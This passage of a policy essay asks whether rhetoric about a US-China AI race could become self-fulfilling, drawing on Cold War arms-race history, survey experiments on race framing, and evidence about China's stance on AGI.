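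There are other explanations for the Soviet build-up. According to the June 1961 estimate, the Soviets were already working towards several hundred launchers, although the estimate was wrong about much else. Another possible cause is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a book on the American official Paul Nitze, Soviet leaders resolved after the crisis never again to confront the United States from weakness. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, concluded that the Soviets built up whether the Americans did or not. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American spending on strategic forces had been falling since about 1961. He had been a leading figure at RAND during the missile gap and had a reputation to defend, but anyone who thinks each side was simply responding to the other still has to explain the falling budgets.

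Belfield adds that correcting the mistake may also have done damage. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, gave a speech signalling that the Americans knew there was no gap. It came four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, and the Soviets took it as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, they tested the largest nuclear bomb in history. Belfield thinks the episode may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, but this is speculation.

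### Bombers and biological weapons

The missile gap followed a similar scare about bombers. From 1954 to 1957 American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, built only 93 in total, and could not reach the continental United States with them. These figures leave out the Bear, the other Soviet heavy bomber. The June 1961 estimate was that the Soviets had about 150 heavy bombers and tankers, and that some 200 bombers of all kinds could reach North America and return. The Americans overestimated the threat by less than Belfield's figures suggest, but the race was still mistaken, since the Soviets never built nearly as many heavy bombers as the Americans had feared.

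In the 1970s, Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics and wrongly expected it to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Partly for this reason, they broke the treaty themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had publicly renounced American biological weapons in 1969 and had ended the programme. The United States did not restart it, so the Soviet belief was mistaken but not self-fulfilling. The case also shows how little reassurance can achieve, because neither the treaty nor Nixon's sincere public promise convinced the Soviets.

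A reader of Belfield's essay offered a Japanese example closer to the criticism of safety advocates. Before the Second World War, Western authors wrote about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it. The Japanese supposedly concluded that Western countries must have such weapons, and developed their own. The reader gave no source for this.

### Was it wrong to arm?

A decision that rests on a false belief may still be a good decision. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the state's situation requires a build-up, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. Arming is "suboptimal" if it poorly fits the state's security environment. Glaser argues that such races make the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely.

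Belfield and Ruhl applied this idea to claims of new races in AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. But they also said that some mistaken sprints are still the best choice, and that the atomic scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given the limited intelligence available to them. In a reply to Belfield's essay, Ruhl had warned of hindsight bias and asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. Belfield agreed that the early decisions on both the bomb and missiles were defensible, and found it more striking that the build-ups continued after the truth was known.

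I think this is right about where the weakest decisions lie, but

 the early decisions on missiles had a weaker excuse. In 1942 nobody on the American side had good evidence against a German bomb, whereas by 1960 the Army and Navy were already giving much lower figures for Soviet missiles than the Air Force.

### RAND and the AI risk community

Belfield's essay also describes the people who made the mistake. Ellsberg had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, yet at RAND he worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a Soviet attack. He and a colleague declined to join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. He told The Real News Network that he and his colleagues had seen the Soviet leaders as "Hitler with nuclear weapons". In his memoir he wrote that they had been "countering an illusory threat" and had "unintentionally, yet inexcusably"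 made the world less safe.

Belfield called the resemblance to the AI risk community striking, citing the urgency, the sense of mission and secret insight, the blunt debates, the high starting salaries and the lack of diversity. Belfield had heard people in AI say the same things about pensions. Belfield worried that such people would one day see an "AGI gap", in which a rival had perhaps a 10% chance of getting to AGI first, and would campaign for a sprint costing 0.4% of US GDP, or about $84 billion a year. Belfield thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. Some people have since called for such a project.

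The comparison is useful mainly as a reminder that intelligence and good intentions didn't protect the people at RAND from error. A similar atmosphere doesn't show that the AI risk community is wrong about anything, since people facing a real emergency would also work long hours and neglect their pensions.

Belfield's first lesson is to make sure you are in a race before you back a sprint. That means tracking a rival's spending, computing power and leading researchers, including whether any suddenly stop publishing. This may be harder for AI than it was for missiles, which satellites could eventually photograph. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily trying to copy them.

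Another lesson is that secrecy can keep a mistaken belief alive at home, but can also stop it from provoking a rival into a real race. Ellsberg wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing", because access to secret estimates made him trust them. Secrecy also kept the corrected missile figures from the public. In the German case, however, secrecy gave the rival nothing to react to.

Finally, Belfield urges scientists not to give up their power too easily. One reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts can refuse to join the campaign for a sprint, and can leave if there turns out to be no race. Rotblat's example is not encouraging, since the Manhattan Project continued after he left.

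### Rivals that were underestimated

Belfield chose cases in which the belief in a race was wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such beliefs are wrong. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one four years after Hiroshima. Wohlstetter argued that the United States underestimated Soviet missile deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, when it overestimated them. Belfield mentioned the error about the Soviet bomb, but a reader pointed out that it had no effect on the essay's conclusions.

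Belfield accepted that the essay could not establish a general pattern, and described it as a cautionary tale meant to make people check whether they are in Ellsberg's situation. Fear and the money that armed forces and their suppliers stand to gain are reasons to expect overestimates to be more common than underestimates. To test this, someone would have to collect cases without knowing in advance how they ended, including those in which a government dismissed a rival that really was racing. Belfield said they would like somebody to do this.

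## Does hearing about a race change what people want?

The historical cases show what governments did while they believed in a race, but not what they would have done otherwise. Survey experiments can test the effect of race talk more directly, at least on ordinary people. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions, so a large difference in the answers probably comes from the messages.

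### A small effect from one message

In 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment of this kind on AI, with 2,000 American adults. They published it in 2019 through GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons.

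About a quarter of the respondents read nothing more. The others each read one of three messages, whose wording is in GovAI's *Appendix B*:

- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a White House security official comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush out military AI that they couldn't control, and quoted Elon Musk's remark about a third world war.
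- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI and on using it for the good of the world.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

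| Message | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

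The 27% is the fall in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*, gave "don't know" answers the overall average. Scored this way, the published answers average about 0.61 without a message and 0.45 with the war-risk message, a difference of about 0.17 on a scale that spans four points. If the average had started at 0.2, the same change would be a fall of more than 80%.

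Even this small effect is uncertain. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and had almost no effect, so the effect here may have come from Musk's remark, or from chance. By a rough calculation, it is about two and a half times its standard error. That would be convincing for a single comparison, but Zhang and Dafoe made six, and the usual correction for six comparisons requires a slightly larger ratio.

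The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the race narrative, because all four groups had just read that an arms race was beginning. The nationalist message may have failed because race talk doesn't affect people, or because the opening text had already affected everyone. Many respondents probably believed in a race beforehand. In another part of the survey, described in GovAI's *Appendix C*, respondents on average gave a 60% chance that a US-China arms race would affect large numbers of Americans.

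In a better test, researchers would tell all participants about Chinese and American investment in AI, but describe it as a race to only half of them. They would then ask everyone whether they thought China was racing and what the United States should do. The answers would show whether the description changes people's beliefs about China, and whether those beliefs change the policy they want.

### If other countries build the weapons first

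A more recent experiment comes closer to this, though it is about weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), a study of 2,500 Americans, found that people supported lethal autonomous weapons (which can select and attack targets without a human decision) more after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI in war.

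The study treats the result as evidence that security concerns can override people's objections to such weapons. But news about allies also raised support, and an ally's weapons pose little threat. Some respondents may have thought the weapons were more acceptable, or harder to avoid, if other countries were building them.

Opinion polls show a similar pattern. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% if other countries developed them first. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, which puts the sample at 3,128 adults. Despite that headline, the question was about other countries in general. An earlier poll by Brookings,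 a Washington think tank, found that support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so.

These polls asked people to imagine that a rival was building weapons. They didn't give anyone a reason to believe it, so they show what people think they would want in a race, but not whether race talk persuades them that one is happening.

Gallup's results give some idea of which game ordinary people think they are in. If everyone who supported the weapons in the first question still supported them in the second, then 39% would build them whatever other countries did, 32% would oppose them either way, and 14% would support them only if rivals were building them. Only the last group behaves like a player in an assurance game. It is a minority, but large enough to raise support for the weapons from 39% to a majority of 53%.

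The same public also favours an international agreement. In the summer of 2025, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The figure was 81% a year earlier. People can want a ban and still want to build the weapons if there is no ban and other countries are building them. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, too, people's answers on military investment were almost unrelated to their answers on cooperation.

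Many people favour a middle course that could still alarm a rival. In a poll published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, only 21% of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them.

One informal pilot experiment, with 42 participants from an online discussion group, directly tested whether talk of conflict over AI is self-fulfilling. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommended a military strike on China, which was about to hand control of its armed forces to a rapidly improving AI. Of these, 38% authorised the strike.

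All the participants then estimated the chances of cooperation over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave, on average, a 19% chance that the two countries would agree to a robust pause in AI development, compared with 13% in the other group. For a jointly monitored research project, the figures were 20% and 13%. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the self-fulfilling argument, but with about twenty people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. The estimates also measure how likely people thought cooperation was, which may differ from how much they wanted it.

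### Respondents in China and elsewhere

Some recent studies include Chinese respondents, but they don't test how people in China respond to hearing that the United States is racing.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which made no significant difference to support for using autonomous weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects across the countries. The experiment tested support for using a weapon against an existing enemy, so it doesn't show whether people would want to build one because a rival might.

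Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The difference in China was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers may be protecting their countries' competitive position. That would fit the self-fulfilling argument, but the experiment didn't vary what people heard about a rival, and Chinese and American respondents may differ from the rest for many other reasons.

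In a third study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. They expected people who saw AI as risky to support military AI less, but found that they supported it more. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, safety advocates' warnings about AI could persuade some listeners that their own armed forces need it. But the survey result is a correlation, and in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the only message with a clear effect was a warning, which slightly reduced support for military investment.

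### Safety rules or the American lead

Most Americans already believe there is a race. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 85% said countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. At least 65% of Americans must therefore both believe countries are competing and want to keep the rules.

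Gallup's question mentioned slower development, but not the possibility of losing to China. The polling company Change Research included that possibility in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans, too, supported regulation on these terms than opposed it. Voters did care about the race, since the company's March 2025 survey had found majority support for keeping the American lead and slowing China's development.

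How much Americans care about leading in AI depends partly on how pollsters ask. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) had 2,000 people rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. It found that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6, and concluded that the public saw AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) had 3,488 adults choose from worded answers in June 2026. In that survey, 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Someone who would choose 6 on RAND's scale may well choose "somewhat important" on Pew's, which hardly means they want the country to win whatever the consequences.

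RAND also found that people who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND took this to mean that the worry comes from people's general views of China, not from fears about AI in particular. If that is right, a story about an AI race may draw on an existing rivalry more than it creates a new one.

Many Americans also think the United States is behind. Pew found that 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Similarly, in 2018, 53% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% said the same of American research. Zhang and Dafoe cited an estimate from that year that China's AI capability was about half of America's, and warned that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions.

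So people can believe in the race, and even that China is ahead, and still want strict safety rules. This counts against the idea that once people hear of a race, they will give up safety to win it. But support for rules might have been even higher without the race narrative. People also didn't have to give anything up to answer the questions, and their views might change if China announced a breakthrough or a new rule took away a product they used.

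### The people who make the decisions

The self-fulfilling argument depends mostly on the beliefs of a few officials and executives, who decide how much to spend on data centres, how long to test a model and whether to propose a treaty. None of the surveys above sampled these people specifically.

One experiment did involve politicians. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only introduced the think tank helping with the study. The stories and the information emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff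 and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

Stories increased engagement by 34% over the basic email, and expert information increased it by 28%. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics. So emphasizing competition was not an especially good way to get legislators' attention, at least in 2021. But Schiff and Schiff measured link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance, not what anyone thought about China or how they voted. A legislator might click on a story about competition to argue against it. State legislators can pass safety rules for AI, but they don't negotiate with China or run AI companies.

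Inferring the beliefs of national leaders from those of the public is risky. A security adviser who receives regular intelligence reports on China may ignore a paragraph that would sway a survey respondent, but may take a secret report very seriously, as Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND did with the missile estimates. An executive may have billions of dollars at stake and know far more than the public about how close competitors are. Survey experiments also report averages. A message that alarmed one person in fifty would barely change the average, but it could change national policy if that person were the president.

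Governments can also go against public opinion for a long time. GovAI's *Executive summary* of the 2018 survey noted that public opinion had done little to shape discussion of AI policy, although Zhang and Dafoe expected it to matter more over time. In the 2026 study, Lundgren and Tallberg found that, of the major powers' approaches, the American emphasis on innovation and market-led governance was the least consistent with public preferences, even among Americans. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) also described a gap between voters and people in power on the AI race. The poll it covered was commissioned by a group that campaigns for responsible use of AI on behalf of musicians, actors and other artists.

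Public opinion still has some influence, because legislators need votes. But polls may make decision-makers look more cautious than they are. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Most officials and executives come from this group, though very few people in it make decisions about frontier models or relations with China.

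## Is China racing the United States to AGI, and has American talk changed its course?

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies compete hard for customers. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, counted around a dozen major AI developers each in China and the United States in 2025. This commercial competition is real, but people dispute whether the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI before the United States does. If it isn't, the American fear of losing resembles the fear of a German atomic bomb during the Second World War. If it starts to, we would want to know whether American talk contributed.

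### The case that China is not racing

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 paper, disputes the claim. It circulated in 2025 and became a book chapter in 2026. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the story of China and the United States racing to dominate the world was a fiction at first and "in significant regards remains" one. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that no country can race alone, and that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that there is a race to AGI, but says the companies in it are mostly American and are racing each other.

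The main documentary evidence is the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI. Transformer reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan aims to spread AI through the economy, above all to raise growth and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way wants factories and hospitals to adopt it, and gains little from having it a few months before anyone else.

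Other observers describe China's motives similarly. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) links the policy to raising productivity as growth slows, but also mentions national security. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

A secret programme might not appear in China's published plans, just as the Manhattan Project didn't appear in American ones. How the state uses computing power is better evidence. A serious state-led attempt to build AGI by the American method would require pooling that power, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Somebody would probably notice if the government did, because chips are scarce and a dozen competing companies would have fewer of them.

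In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke likewise saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They pointed out that the government was helping smaller firms as well as large ones get computing power and data. In April 2025 it also passed a law promising private businesses stronger protection, which they read as a sign of looser state control.

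Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion. But in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan cites estimates that American spending on data centres and other computing infrastructure will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Alibaba's whole plan is about a twentieth of that.

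The gap is better evidence of what Chinese companies can do than of what they want to do. A company that can't buy the best chips won't build the largest data centres, however much it wants AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan attributes Chinese developers' interest in efficiency, adoption and robots both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. We would learn more about what Chinese companies want if they could buy as many chips as they liked.

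Beliefs about AGI differ too. According to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. Chan summed up the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that officials take AI very seriously but don't base their plans on AGI.

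These accounts are not fully independent. The Transformer journalist was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the articles often draw on the same few experts on Chinese AI. But the AI+ plan and the lack of pooled computing power are facts that anyone can check.

### Signs of a shift

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot, another leading developer, also names AGI as a goal.

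Some companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The blogger jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He had the impression that Chinese companies were beginning to believe in AGI, but not in superintelligence.

A 2026 article in The Wire China says that two state-of-the-art models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, shocked people who had thought Chinese laboratories weren't working at the frontier. According to the article, these people were mistaken because they inferred the laboratories' goals from Beijing's emphasis on economic growth.

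DeepSeek and Moonshot also have strong models and the stated goal of building AGI, which weakens one part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies. But a company's ambitions are poor evidence of its government's. OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing AGI while Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, was calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

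The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the strongest claim about the Chinese government. It describes a system in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. It cites the release of DeepSeek's R1 model and Wu's remarks as signs that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. This inference has some basis, because companies and the state are closer in China than in the United States, but an executive who wants to sell shares could say the same thing without official encouragement. A state can also build many computing centres without reserving them for a single attempt at AGI.

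The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is better evidence because it is the government's own document. It includes an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

Much depends on how 通用人工智能 is translated. It can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and the second sounds more like a versatile tool than a machine that matches human experts. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the second reading was safe for documents from 2017 but no longer is. The new plan discusses general-purpose large models separately, so 通用人工智能 presumably refers to something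 else.

Qian is probably right about the meaning, but "explore" is a cautious verb, and the clause contains no deadline or budget. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, noted that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter replied that even a short mention matters because five-year plans usually influence which provincial leaders are promoted, and therefore where they direct public money.

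Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics could cite, as another possible sign of a race, a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Bank of China has also announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). Both would fit a state race to AGI, but governments also protect and finance industries simply because they consider them important.

The Communist Party has also begun to discuss the dangers of very powerful AI. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for slowing AI development. It could be a step towards restraint,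 but officials who come to believe that AI could be that powerful may also decide that China needs to have it first.

As of late 2026, leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and the Chinese government takes the idea more seriously than it did two years earlier, but nobody has shown that the state is organising a race. By a similar standard, the American government isn't clearly racing either, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government sure that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world probably wouldn't let its rival buy chips that could help it get there first.

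### American moves and Chinese responses

If American talk has pushed China towards a race, Chinese policy should have changed after the talk and in ways that other events don't explain. The main events since 2015 are these:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | | "Made in China 2025" plan for advanced manufacturing |
| July 2017 | | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| Late 2017 to 2021 | Contractors, executives and a national commission warn of losing to China | |
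| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment; more follow | Larger effort to make chips at home |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Companies develop rival models; work on an AI law begins by mid-2023 |
| November 2024 | Congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme | No equivalent visible by September 2025 |
| April 2025 | Ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Limits on exports of critical minerals and rare earths by May |
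| July 2025 | Action plan declares a race | Premier proposes global cooperation on AI governance |
| March 2026 | | Five-Year Plan mentions AGI |

The 2017 plan came before most of the American talk, so the talk can't have caused it. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began that year, when technology and defence circles noticed the plan. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists the plan among several national initiatives that already touched on AI. American policy may still have had some influence on it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that the Obama administration had started work on a federal approach to AI in 2016. If that influenced the plan, China was copying another government's interest in a technology, which can happen without anybody mentioning a race.

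China's clearest response to the United States is its effort to make its own chips. Chan says the export controls gave Chinese policymakers and the chip industry a strong incentive to reproduce almost the entire global supply chain at home, which no country has done. Triolo adds that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the national commission that recommended tighter controls, has more or less conceded that they accelerated Chinese progress.

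American export controls explain China's push for domestic chips better than American talk of a race does. If the United States had imposed the same limits while citing human rights and never mentioning a race, Chinese companies would still have needed chips, and the government would still have worried about depending on an unfriendly supplier. Talk without controls would have given Chinese companies little reason to buy worse chips at home. But the talk may have mattered indirectly, since fear of losing a race to AGI reportedly helped motivate the controls.

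China had also wanted more advanced domestic manufacturing since at least 2015, and some of the chip effort would probably have happened anyway. David Edelman, a former Obama official who discussed the subject with Chan, asked whether American actions and statements had strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing enough to win support for such a costly programme. He called this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, but added that "we may never know".

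Even if American policy did cause the chip programme, it hasn't yet caused a race to AGI. Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories for now by limiting their computing power for training. The danger is that China may later have its own supply of chips and less reason to care what Washington thinks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that the shortage of computing power was real but that the Chinese industry was adapting to it.

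ChatGPT appeared only a month after the first controls, so we can't tell from the dates which had more influence. But the rush to develop language models looks like a response to ChatGPT, since a chip shortage is a reason to build chip factories rather than chatbots. Later advances have had a similar effect. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap while Anthropic described its Mythos model as edging closer to recursive self-improvement.

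American companies may speed up Chinese ones even without any talk of a race. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often accelerates competitors instead of leaving them behind, because they quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI knowledge. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" and also expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security.

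The expanded AI+ programme has a domestic explanation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the government redoubled its efforts to promote adoption after Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched Western frontier models in 2024. China's limits on mineral exports were a response to American policy. Triolo says they were retaliation for American controls, although the two countries were also fighting over tariffs in the spring of 2025.

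The commission's November 2024 proposal tests the effect of talk more directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that the commission advised Congress to set up a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. If talk alone could start a race, this should have alarmed Beijing, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no Chinese counterpart ten months later. However, that is a short time for a government to respond, and the proposal was only advice to Congress.

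The mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan is the best candidate for an effect of American talk. It came after Americans had discussed AGI as a strategic prize for several years, and Trivium thinks no equally important Chinese document had mentioned AGI before. But DeepSeek's success and Chinese executives' ambitions also preceded the plan, and both could have persuaded planners that AGI deserved attention. To separate these explanations, we would need drafts of the plan or an account from someone who helped write it.

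### Safety advocates in China

American talk of a race could also weaken people in China who want stricter rules. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its action plan. The plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Transformer reports that at one meeting there, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails.

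The mechanism is believable because an official who opposes a safety rule can ask why China should slow down when the United States has just announced that it won't. American companies make the same argument about China. But this is an anecdote about one unnamed participant, relayed by an American who thinks rivalry is the wrong way to frame AI. The participant may also have had reasons to blame Washington, and nobody has identified a Chinese rule that failed because of the plan.

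Public events at the time give a different impression. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. China had also launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes that February. These events don't disprove the anecdote, because a government can promote safety abroad while its officials reject costly rules at home. The *Qiushi* article shows at least that a leading party journal could still publish warnings about AI sixteen months later.

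Even American calls for caution can sound hostile in China. By September 2026 Americans were debating whether to slow AI development. Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that both sides of the debate wanted to hold China back and preserve American dominance. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in spreading this view, and a few experts don't speak for the Chinese government. But if Chinese officials agree with these experts, American safety advocates can't easily reassure China by opposing the race, particularly if they also support export controls.

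### Could China be provoked?

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China is not yet racing but might start if the race narrative takes hold. They noted that neither country had imposed secrecy and technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race. In their view, an American attempt to win could lead to defeat by China, war, or a superintelligence that nobody controls. Defeat and war are familiar risks of arms races, but loss of control is a new one that would make victory worthless.

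Rendall and colleagues connect the risk of war to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If one country seemed to be undergoing an intelligence explosion, its rival might risk a nuclear crisis to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They acknowledge that leaders may instead dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. So wider belief in superintelligence could increase the danger of war even if it also made governments more careful about safety.

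They explain well what might happen after a provocation, but give little evidence that China can be provoked. They cite Werner's 2024 essay for the claim that China may feel compelled to race, but that essay is an argument, not a study of Chinese decisions. The historical record doesn't settle the matter. The Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles after the American build-up, but the United States didn't restart its biological weapons programme in response to the Soviet one.

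China's behaviour so far is also puzzling if it is playing the assurance game described earlier. In that example, a country should race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 1/3. The American government has stated in a published document that it is in a race. If Beijing believed this and had the payoffs in the example, it should already have started racing.

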